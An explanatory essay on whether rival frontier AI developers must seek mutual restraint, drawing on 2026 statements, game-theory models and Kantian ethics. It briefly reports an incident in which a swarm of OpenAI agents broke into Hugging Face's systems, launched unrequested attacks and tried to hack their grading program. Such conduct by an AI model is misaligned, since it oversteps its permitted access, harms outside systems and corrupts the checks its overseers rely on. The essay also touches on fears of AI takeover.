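# The duty of competing AI developers to seek mutual restraint

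## What competing AI developers are asked to seek, and who has called for it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In 2026 there are only a handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and they compete hard for customers, staff and investors. The heads of several of these companies say the competition is dangerous because it pushes each of them to build stronger systems before anyone knows how to control them. Their companies are still building such systems, and they say no company can slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it.

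A person can, without contradiction, think a race reckless and still have a reason to take part, if dropping out would change only who wins. But when a company defends itself by saying it would slow down if the others did, outsiders may fairly ask what it is doing to get them to slow down.

One answer is that the company has a duty to seek mutual restraint, meaning limits on AI development that each competitor observes on condition that the others do too. The company may keep competing in the meantime, but it must work for rules that would bind everyone, including itself. The duty has five parts, each with an example from 2026.

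1. To propose mutual restraint. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan for slowing the whole industry.
2. To accept fair proposals from others. OpenAI soon committed itself to the first step of Amodei's plan, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).
3. To lobby for binding rules, meaning limits backed by a penalty that the bound party cannot waive for itself. OpenAI announced the same month that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.
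4. To make one's own restraint verifiable. Anthropic agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with offices, access badges and company laptops, who can watch its safety practices from within.
5. To take affordable first steps. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and did not ask its rivals to do likewise, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

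Some parts of the duty demand much more than others. Writing an essay takes some time and brings some ridicule, while a binding rule, once in force, may make a company lose its lead. Meta's place on the list is also a little odd because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown, but a company can evidently carry out one part of the duty while refusing the rest.

None of this requires a developer to stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A developer can say all this and still accept the five parts. Its main complaint against stopping alone is that rivals pick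 up whatever it gives up, and a limit that also binds the rivals removes most of that complaint. Some of it remains, because a competitor outside the agreement still limits how much those inside it can slow down. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as American firms lead China's.

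A developer could train its models more slowly, which is probably what most people picture as restraint. It could also hold a finished model back from release until someone has tested it. Musk has suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, and Amodei asked in June that government be able to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Or a developer could limit its use of AI to do the research that produces more capable AI. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and much of the alarm of 2026 concerns it. The choice of target matters because a rule about release lets a company use an unreleased model for its own research for as long as it likes.

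Most of those calling for restraint in 2026 used the word "pacing", which means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress under pacing to stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be".

### The calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories paused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still thinks the request made little sense then, because nobody could have put the extra months to good use. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their misbehavior would have been like studying human psychology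 by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argues, provide rich evidence of how AI goes wrong, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

That reason concerns technical research, but the letter was also meant to allow time to build institutions, and the years since have brought little progress there. In July 2026 a large group of people in the industry complained that the world still lacked the technical or political means to slow AI deliberately.

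Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By 19 September it had 1,386. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

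The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, and left open when anyone should use it. News outlets took this as a demand for a slowdown, and ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), is typical. The modest request may explain why so wide a range of people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Some added comments that went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival therefore depended on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, warned that only an international effort would work and that a badly designed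 one could do harm.

Amodei went beyond the July request on Saturday 12 September, when he wrote that the industry must actually slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, launching attacks nobody had asked for and trying to hack the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

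The plan he attached to this has three steps, each of which needs the consent of more parties than the one before:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
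2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that the law stands in the way of some such agreements and that the companies would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, so far as each side can verify what the other does.

He did not insist on taking them strictly in order.

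Within nine hours of the essay's publication, leaders of the four biggest American laboratories had publicly favored a slower pace. Berkowitz put the essay's publication at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

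Three of the four had only endorsed a direction, in a line or two on social media, and Berkowitz observed that nobody yet knew whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Four days later, Huamani surveyed the industry and listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as committed to embedded evaluators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also liked the evaluators but objected to leaving a handful of companies in control of the effort.

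David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March, objected the same night. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. He refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Two days later he said that companies have a basic obligation to make their products safe and should not use it to bargain for exemptions, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg. He did agree that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea, provided the auditors were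 independent. That same Monday, Trump dismissed the fear of runaway AI in a string of posts and told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the push to slow down was political, in a phone call that Huang took on stage.

Zuckerberg dissented in a different tone. He wrote that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safety requires, and can do so without anyone's permission. He pointed to the delay of Muse. He also urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. This is a kind of restraint, but he left each company to adopt it for itself. He still held this view ten days later, when Reuters published *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

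By November the argument had turned to legislation, and Amodei's second essay outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other voluntary steps, and that the White House, in an accord, now advocated something similar for the whole industry.

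### Four ways of judging the duty

Some people hold that the duty is real and demanding, and that a developer does not fulfil it by publishing a plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of what Amodei asks of Congress but criticises Anthropic's conduct. Amodei's strategy is to stay near the front and pull competitors towards better practices by example. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example draws its rivals into that race as well as a race to improve practices, which is a bad trade-off if the example is "woefully inadequate".

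Others would accept a weaker duty, under which a company must sincerely seek mutual restraint but may carry on if the attempt fails. Amodei's phrase "we owe it to humanity to try" fits this reading, although his own actions have gone somewhat further. The argument for the weaker duty rests on the pressures that companies face. Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies also faced pressure from investors, who do not reward delay, because they were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

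A third group sees all this as cover for self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that this makes little difference. The plan would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has, Anthropic can revise its promises when they become inconvenient, and its concern for safety has not led it to delay its own share sale. (Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.) Karpf adds that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires them and can punish the bank, whereas evaluators a company admits voluntarily will tend to end up working for it.

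This last point is a good one, but it is an argument against voluntary promises and for the duty's third part, lobbying for binding rules. And when Karpf writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, he leaves out Amodei's call for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's suspicion that a company will lobby only for rules that suit it still stands, and Sacks shares it. Both men cite Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants companies held liable for the harm their products do. But Karpf wants a more aggressive regulator, while Sacks does not want the government to approve models at all.

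Finally, some people think restraint itself is a mistake. Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026) and that market forces make new laws unnecessary. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most of these models run, so he too could be accused of self-interest. Other opponents of restraint are more concerned that Chinese companies would use any American pause to catch up.

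Zuckerberg and Sacks do not quite belong there. They reject making a slowdown conditional on what everyone else does, but neither objects to a company slowing down. For a developer that believes the race is dangerous, their advice is harsher than the duty to seek restraint, because it amounts to telling the developer to slow down now, alone, and bear the loss. To decline this advice, the developer would have to show that slowing alone would achieve little or that the loss would be too great, and that depends on what its rivals would do next.

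## When restraint pays only if others restrain too

Whether a developer gains by slowing down depends on what its rivals do, which depends in turn on what they expect it to do. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such choices, can't determine what a company owes anyone, but it helps distinguish good excuses for not slowing down from bad ones. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did is in a different situation from one that would lose by slowing down whatever its rivals did. People who discuss the AI race often confuse these situations, although they call for different remedies.

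### Two developers, four outcomes

Suppose only two developers exist, equally strong, and each must choose whether to pace or race before knowing the other's choice. We score each outcome for a developer by everything that developer cares about, including its profit, its reputation, and the chance of a disaster that would harm it along with everyone else. Each gets 10 if both pace and 4 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 7 and the pacer gets 0.

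Here each developer wants to do whatever the other does. If its rival paces, a developer gets 10 from pacing and 7 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 0 from pacing and 4 from racing. Economists call this an assurance game, a name that comes from Amartya Sen, who analysed it in 1967. It is also known as the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). In the passage, a group of hunters can catch a deer if every man stays at his post, but when a hare runs past, one of them leaves to chase it and the others lose the deer. On the usual modern reading, each hunter would rather have his share of the deer than a hare, and chases the hare only because he cannot count on the others to stay.

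Pacing brings a developer 10 if its rival also paces and 0 if the rival races, while racing brings 7 if the rival paces and 4 if it races. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing brings 10p on average and racing brings 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Pacing is therefore better when 10p exceeds 4 + 3p, that is, when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Two developers who are each 55% sure that the other will pace will both race and get 4, although each would gladly have paced if it were sure that the other would.

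If the lone racer's payoff rises from 7 to 12, perhaps because the first company to automate its research would take most of the market, racing brings 4 + 8p. Pacing beats that only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing, 12 against 10. Both developers reason this way and end up with 4 each when they could have had 10, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Sen argued in 1967 that this problem and the assurance game need different solutions. People in an assurance game will keep an agreement without enforcement if each believes the others will keep it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each will break it even when sure the others will keep it.

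Suppose, then, that a law takes 3 from any developer that races. A lone racer now gets 9, and two racers get 1 each. A developer that trusts its rival prefers to pace, by 10 to 9, and one that distrusts it prefers to race, by 1 to 0, so the penalty has turned the dilemma back into an assurance game. Pacing is best once confidence exceeds 50%. A penalty of 5 leaves a lone racer with 7 and two racers with −1 each, and then pacing is best whatever the rival does. The break points lie at 2 and 4. A penalty of 1 would change nobody's choice, so a company could support one that small and go on racing exactly as before. (If some offenders escape notice, the penalty that counts is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection.)

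Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the AI version, the lone racer still gets 12 and the lone pacer 0, but a race between two developers so often ends in catastrophe that each gets −5. A developer now wants to do the opposite of its rival. It should pace if it expects the rival to race, and race if it is more than 71% sure that the rival will pace, so more trust makes things worse by encouraging developers to race.

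| Game | Both pace | Lone racer | Lone pacer | Both race | Pacing is best if the rival's chance of pacing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 10 | 7 | 0 | 4 | above 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | no figure is enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma, penalty of 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | above 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, penalty of 5 | 10 | 7 | 0 | −1 | any figure |
| Chicken | 10 | 12 | 0 | −5 | below 71% |

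If developers are in an assurance game, each would hold back as long as it could count on the others to do the same. Their main duty to one another is then to provide that assurance. Each should say that it is willing to hold back, give the others a way to check, and stop doing things that suggest otherwise, such as boasting that nobody will ever catch up. A law would help, but developers could restrain themselves without one.

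In a prisoner's dilemma, assurances do not help even when everyone believes them, because a company that is certain its rival will pace still does better by racing, which gives it a payoff of 12. The main duty in that case is to seek a binding rule, since only a change in the payoffs will make pacing the better choice for either company.

In Chicken, by contrast, slowing down is the less bad option when a rival races, so "Our rival would only race on" is no excuse for racing. Developers should also avoid bluffing. A public vow never to slow down may force the rival to give way, but if both developers make it, both keep racing, which is the worst outcome for each.

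### Willing if others are willing

Thomas Hobbes dealt with the same difficulty in *Leviathan* (1651). He lists "laws of nature", rules that people who want to stay alive can work out by reason. The second comes close to a duty to seek restraint: a man should be willing, when others are too, to give up his right to do as he likes, and should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Such laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so a person must want them to take effect, but they bind his conduct (*in foro externo*) only where he has enough security that others will observe them too. Hobbes's reason is that someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

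Hobbes's argument might excuse a developer for racing while it has no security, but hardly for doing nothing to obtain any. He says that anyone who has sufficient security and still ignores the laws of nature is seeking war. He describes the inner obligation as "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". A person who really tries to make peace looks for partners, makes offers, and helps to set up the power that would make promises safe to keep. Hobbes also thought words too weak to hold ambitious men to a bargain, so he would probably have much preferred lobbying for a law to signing pledges. But his laws rest on self-preservation, so they give little reason for restraint to a company that expects to survive the race unharmed.

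In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to explain cooperation with less reliance on enforcement. He compares a straightforward maximizer, who does whatever benefits them most on each occasion, with a constrained maximizer. The constrained maximizer keeps to a joint plan that benefits everyone in it, even when they could gain more by cheating, as long as they expect the others to keep to it too. They act like a straightforward maximizer towards people they distrust. Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers can do better in the end, because people cooperate only with those they expect to keep to the plan.

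Whether constraint pays depends on how well developers can read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, without a penalty, two constrained developers who recognise each other each get 10 instead of 4. If a constrained developer mistakes an unconstrained rival for a constrained one, it falls from 4 to 0 while the rival rises from 4 to 12. On Gauthier's formula, if half of all developers are constrained, constraint pays when mutual recognition is more than twice as likely as being duped. If only one in ten is constrained, mutual recognition has to be more than seven times as likely.

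Critics such as Derek Parfit replied that a disposition may be worth having even if acting on it is irrational when cheating would bring a gain. A company's character is also harder for a rival to judge than a person's, because it can change with the company's chief executive or its need for money. Sen had suggested more modestly in the 1970s that people in a prisoner's dilemma would do better, even by their own selfish preferences, if they all acted as though they were in an assurance game. He offered this as an account of what a morality might ask of people. It fits well with conditional cooperation, under which a developer should treat a rival's restraint as a reason for its own rather than as a chance to gain an advantage.

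### From "it would pay us all" to "each ought"

Both developers would be better off if both paced, but it doesn't follow that each ought to pace. In the assurance game, a developer that paces alone gets nothing, and even the total for the two companies falls from 8 to 7, so someone who cared equally about both would have no reason to pace alone. Anthropic made the practical version of this point in a passage that Lawfare quotes, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Each developer does, however, have a reason to want both to pace, and to devote some resources to bringing that about. Donald Regan's theory is one attempt to say how much more follows. It holds that each person should do their part in the best plan open to whoever is willing to join.

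Another gap in the argument is that a gain for all the players does not create a duty, because they may be gaining at somebody else's expense. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war between two companies. Both would profit by ending it, but their customers benefit from it, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices up.

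The duty to seek restraint therefore has to rest on the interests of people outside the payoff table, who would suffer in a disaster but have no part in the companies' choices. A developer could then have the duty even if every company preferred to race. An executive who says he fears for humanity is saying that he cares about the public's losses, so they belong in his company's payoffs. He cannot honestly count only the profits when he explains why the company is unable to slow down.

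### Two early accounts of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

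A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. If μ = 1 and enmity is complete (e = 1), two teams will each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

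Surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams at complete enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing and one third if each knows its own capability. It rises to about 42% if each also knows the other's, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own. And when teams know only their own strength and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

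This seems to count against the idea that developers should be open with one another, but the teams in the model choose only once, cannot respond to what they see and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and suggest that friendlier teams might agree to abandon the race to the bottom.

Six years later Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, asked what would lead companies to make such an agreement. Their condition for cooperation is the general form of the calculation that gave 57% above. A company is more likely to cooperate if it is confident that its rival will show restraint too. It needs less confidence if there is more to gain from restraint together, less to lose from restraint alone, less to gain from racing alone, or more to lose from racing together. If the lone pacer in the assurance game got 2 instead of 0, perhaps because customers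 valued its caution, 40% confidence would be enough. If two racers got 1 each instead of 4, 25% would be enough.

They therefore recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals and risks, working together on shared research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding high standards. A company can do much of this while still competing. By cooperation they mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, and companies that do so may still compete on everything else.

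They also thought one-off games were too pessimistic a guide. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. In a footnote, though, they added that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single game. That possibility was remote in 2019, but it matters much more now that AI does a growing share of AI research, because a company that could pull decisively ahead by cheating once would not have to fear punishment in a later round.

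### Models from 2026

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most useful of the newer models for this question. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens.

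If the risk is low, the firms prefer racing, and an agreement to keep development in pace with safety would not last. Game theorists call this deadlock. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the firms would not want the agreement. Over a middle range of risk, racing and pacing are both stable because each firm will do whichever the other does, as in an assurance game. At high risk, pacing is still stable but all-out racing is not. Faster safety research and greater patience among firms both favour pacing.

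The prisoner's dilemma is not on that list, because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. A similar dilemma arises if a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a lead.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate, for one case in the middle range, what a leader gets if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. They chose the numbers for illustration, and a real company might lose far more. Still, a company that says "we cannot slow down alone" may mean that it would go under or only that it would earn slightly less, and earning slightly less is a poor excuse for endangering the public.

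Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about trust between two firms. A firm that stops cannot start again, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, however great the danger. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to ruin, and both outcomes are stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can help, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

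Accumulating risk can also turn a deadlock into a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get only 1 each, so mutual restraint would not benefit them in a single round. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both are worse off playing unsafe than if both had played safe, yet unsafe play is still the better choice for each of them in every round.

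Most of the remaining models concern states. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repetition, new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make it worse, while shared catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more quickly by assuming that a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Some security officials may think that way, but the formula omits the state's own fear of disaster, which is the main motive that could have led to a different game.

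In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms in a market above a critical size will compete to reach artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Askell and colleagues had foreseen that a company might do this if it thought a rival's victory would be even worse.

### Which game is it?

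Journalists usually call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called it the "classic" one, because everyone may be safer slowing down together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That is equally true of an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would slow down if it knew that its rivals were doing so, which Axios does not mention. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations also spoke of "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but in a true one the assurance he thought the companies wanted would not help, because each would still do better by not slowing down.

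Executives' statements about themselves also suggest an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues the point with simple algebra. Suppose winning the race with an AI under control is worth W, losing control of it costs D, and neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. Building while the other side holds back is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which falls below zero once q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, neither side wants to build if the other will not, and the race is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as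 winning is good, and 50% if it is only equally bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

The post was a reply to people who think any agreement would collapse. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy when a few months' delay might leave a country behind for good. The algebra does not remove that worry, because even in a stag hunt each side has to be sure of the other. The nine-to-one ratio is also a guess, and a commenter objected that a leader might value victory as much as he feared disaster if victory meant escaping old age and death.

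Others doubt that the companies want restraint even if their rivals restrain too. When Anthropic called in June for a way to pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" and that Musk would never slow down. If he is right, the game is a deadlock, and assuring each company that the others would slow down would not change its choice. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay in September is weak evidence against this, since it did not commit him to slowing down.

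Zuckerberg's view implies the opposite. If every laboratory already has an incentive to move at a safe pace, each benefits from restraint whatever the others do, and there is no problem to solve. The payoffs may also depend on the kind of restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

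The developers may be playing different games. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a case between two states in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Companies that disagree about the danger could be in a similar position. Suppose that one developer has the payoffs of the assurance game and the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The second will race whatever it expects the first to do, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Assurances from the first would not change this. A penalty of 3 on both would give the second a reason to pace with a partner it trusted, so a developer that needs only assurance itself may still have to ask for a binding rule.

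## What follows if every developer reasons "better us than them"

A developer that fears AI and builds it anyway usually believes the world is safer with it in the race than out of it, which is a better defence than not wanting to lose. Philosophers call the principle on which someone acts a maxim, and the most important maxim in the industry is this: "I will build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway and I will be more careful."

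Anthropic has come close to saying "better us than them". In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, the company calls its work a calculated bet. It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", laboratories focused on safety should be at the frontier, because otherwise less careful developers will have it to themselves. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and "we aren't confident it will go well". That explains why someone might study AI safety, but not why they would build the technology they worry about.

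In November 2026, Amodei recalled asking himself, years before he founded Anthropic, whether to work in the field. He decided that the danger depended on the choices of the people building AI. Since a fair number of people could build it, he reasoned, a company that built it carefully and led others to do the same could make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. Two months earlier, he had given the other half of the argument, that staying out "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives humanity of the benefits.

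Anthropic's rivals began in a similar way, and each new company gave the next one another competitor to worry about. In a May 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two founded OpenAI with others that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic.

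### Kant's test

Universalization means testing a principle by asking what would follow if everyone in the same position acted on it. Its best-known form is Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on a maxim that one could also will to be a universal law.

To apply the test, one first states the whole maxim, which here is to build dangerous AI (the act) when others will build it anyway (the circumstances) in order to make the outcome less dangerous (the purpose). One then imagines a world in which everyone in those circumstances acts on the maxim, and asks whether anybody there could still achieve the purpose by the act. If nobody could, the maxim involves a contradiction in conception. If somebody could, one asks whether one could want such a world, given what else one wants. If not, the maxim involves a contradiction in the will.

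Korsgaard (1986) explains in *The Right to Lie* that the two failures reveal different kinds of duty. A contradiction in conception reveals a strict duty to do or avoid some particular thing, while a contradiction in the will reveals a looser duty to pursue an end, which leaves open how much a person must do for it.

Kant's best example of a contradiction in conception is borrowing money on a promise one does not mean to keep. If everyone short of cash did this, nobody would believe such promises, so they would no longer get anyone a loan. On Korsgaard's reading, the contradiction is just that the act stops serving its purpose once everyone does it.

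If everyone made false promises, they would destroy the trust that false promises rely on. "Better us than them" can survive being adopted by every developer, because each one that builds helps to make the others' excuse true. Each developer can truthfully say that its rivals would build anyway, but "anyway" is misleading, because far fewer of them would be building if none had accepted the maxim.

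In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster becomes more likely as the number of mutually hostile teams grows. Teams that joined such a race to make it safer would together make it more dangerous, though any one of them might still be right that the others would do worse without it.

Whether this amounts to a contradiction depends on how many people have to fail. Parfit (2002) argued in his Tanner Lectures that no answer works. If a maxim is wrong only when nobody could succeed by acting on it in a world where everyone accepts it, then maxims of self-interested killing and stealing pass the test, since some killers and thieves would still succeed. If a maxim is wrong whenever some people's success prevents others from succeeding, then it is wrong to try to win an Olympic gold medal or become a doctor. Only one laboratory can be the most careful, just as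 only one athlete can win the medal, and there is nothing wrong with trying. The blog post *Parfit and Kant on Universal Law (II)* (2012) gives a Kantian reply that people who all accepted a maxim of harming one another for gain would have to set up conditions that prevented the harm. If so, everyone has a reason to want law when everyone joins the race.

The contradiction in the will is easier to show. A developer that builds AI to reduce the danger would rather nobody reasoned this way than everybody did. In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, neither developer could sensibly prefer universal racing to universal restraint.

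Parfit thought Kant's formula works best in cases like pollution and overfishing, where each person does a little harm to many others and can hardly see that they have done anything wrong. A developer that says its own model adds little to the danger is in much the same position. But Parfit also noted that the formula works well only if the harm falls roughly evenly. His counterexample is a white hotel owner during segregation, who could will that every owner turn away Black guests because nobody would turn him away. An AI takeover would presumably spare no one, so a developer cannot will a race that leads to one. It could more easily will a race that mainly harms people who lose their jobs or whose hospital suffers a cyberattack.

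Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, proposed to fix this by asking what *all* of us could rationally will instead of what each of us could, so that people outside the companies count too. He also wanted to stop judging acts by the policy behind them. An egoist who rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward acts on a maxim that he could not want everyone to adopt, but it would be absurd to say he should have left the child in the water. For the same reason, a developer may sometimes be right to enter a race, for example when its only competitor is reckless, even though "better us than them" fails as a general policy. That failure still shows that "others will build it anyway" is not a sufficient reason.

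### Only one developer can be the most careful

A developer could try to get round the test by describing itself more narrowly. Its maxim might be that a company may build dangerous AI if its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and are worried about safety. Everyone could accept that maxim, since it would apply to very few companies. Korsgaard objects that people who make an exception of themselves treat their own reason as stronger than anyone else's exactly similar reason. The developer would be doing this, because the year its founders left OpenAI gives it no extra reason to build dangerous AI.

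Being more careful is a real reason to build, however, and it could be quite a good principle that the most careful developer may build and the others should stay out. But a developer can act only on its belief that it is the most careful, and several developers can believe this at once. If five do, at least four are wrong, and each of those four probably feels about as sure as the fifth.

The developers may not even mean the same thing by "careful". After quoting Anthropic's text, kouteiheika objected that there was nothing safe about helping the military to kill people, and that the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep AI to themselves. A company might control its systems well and still do badly by both of these standards.

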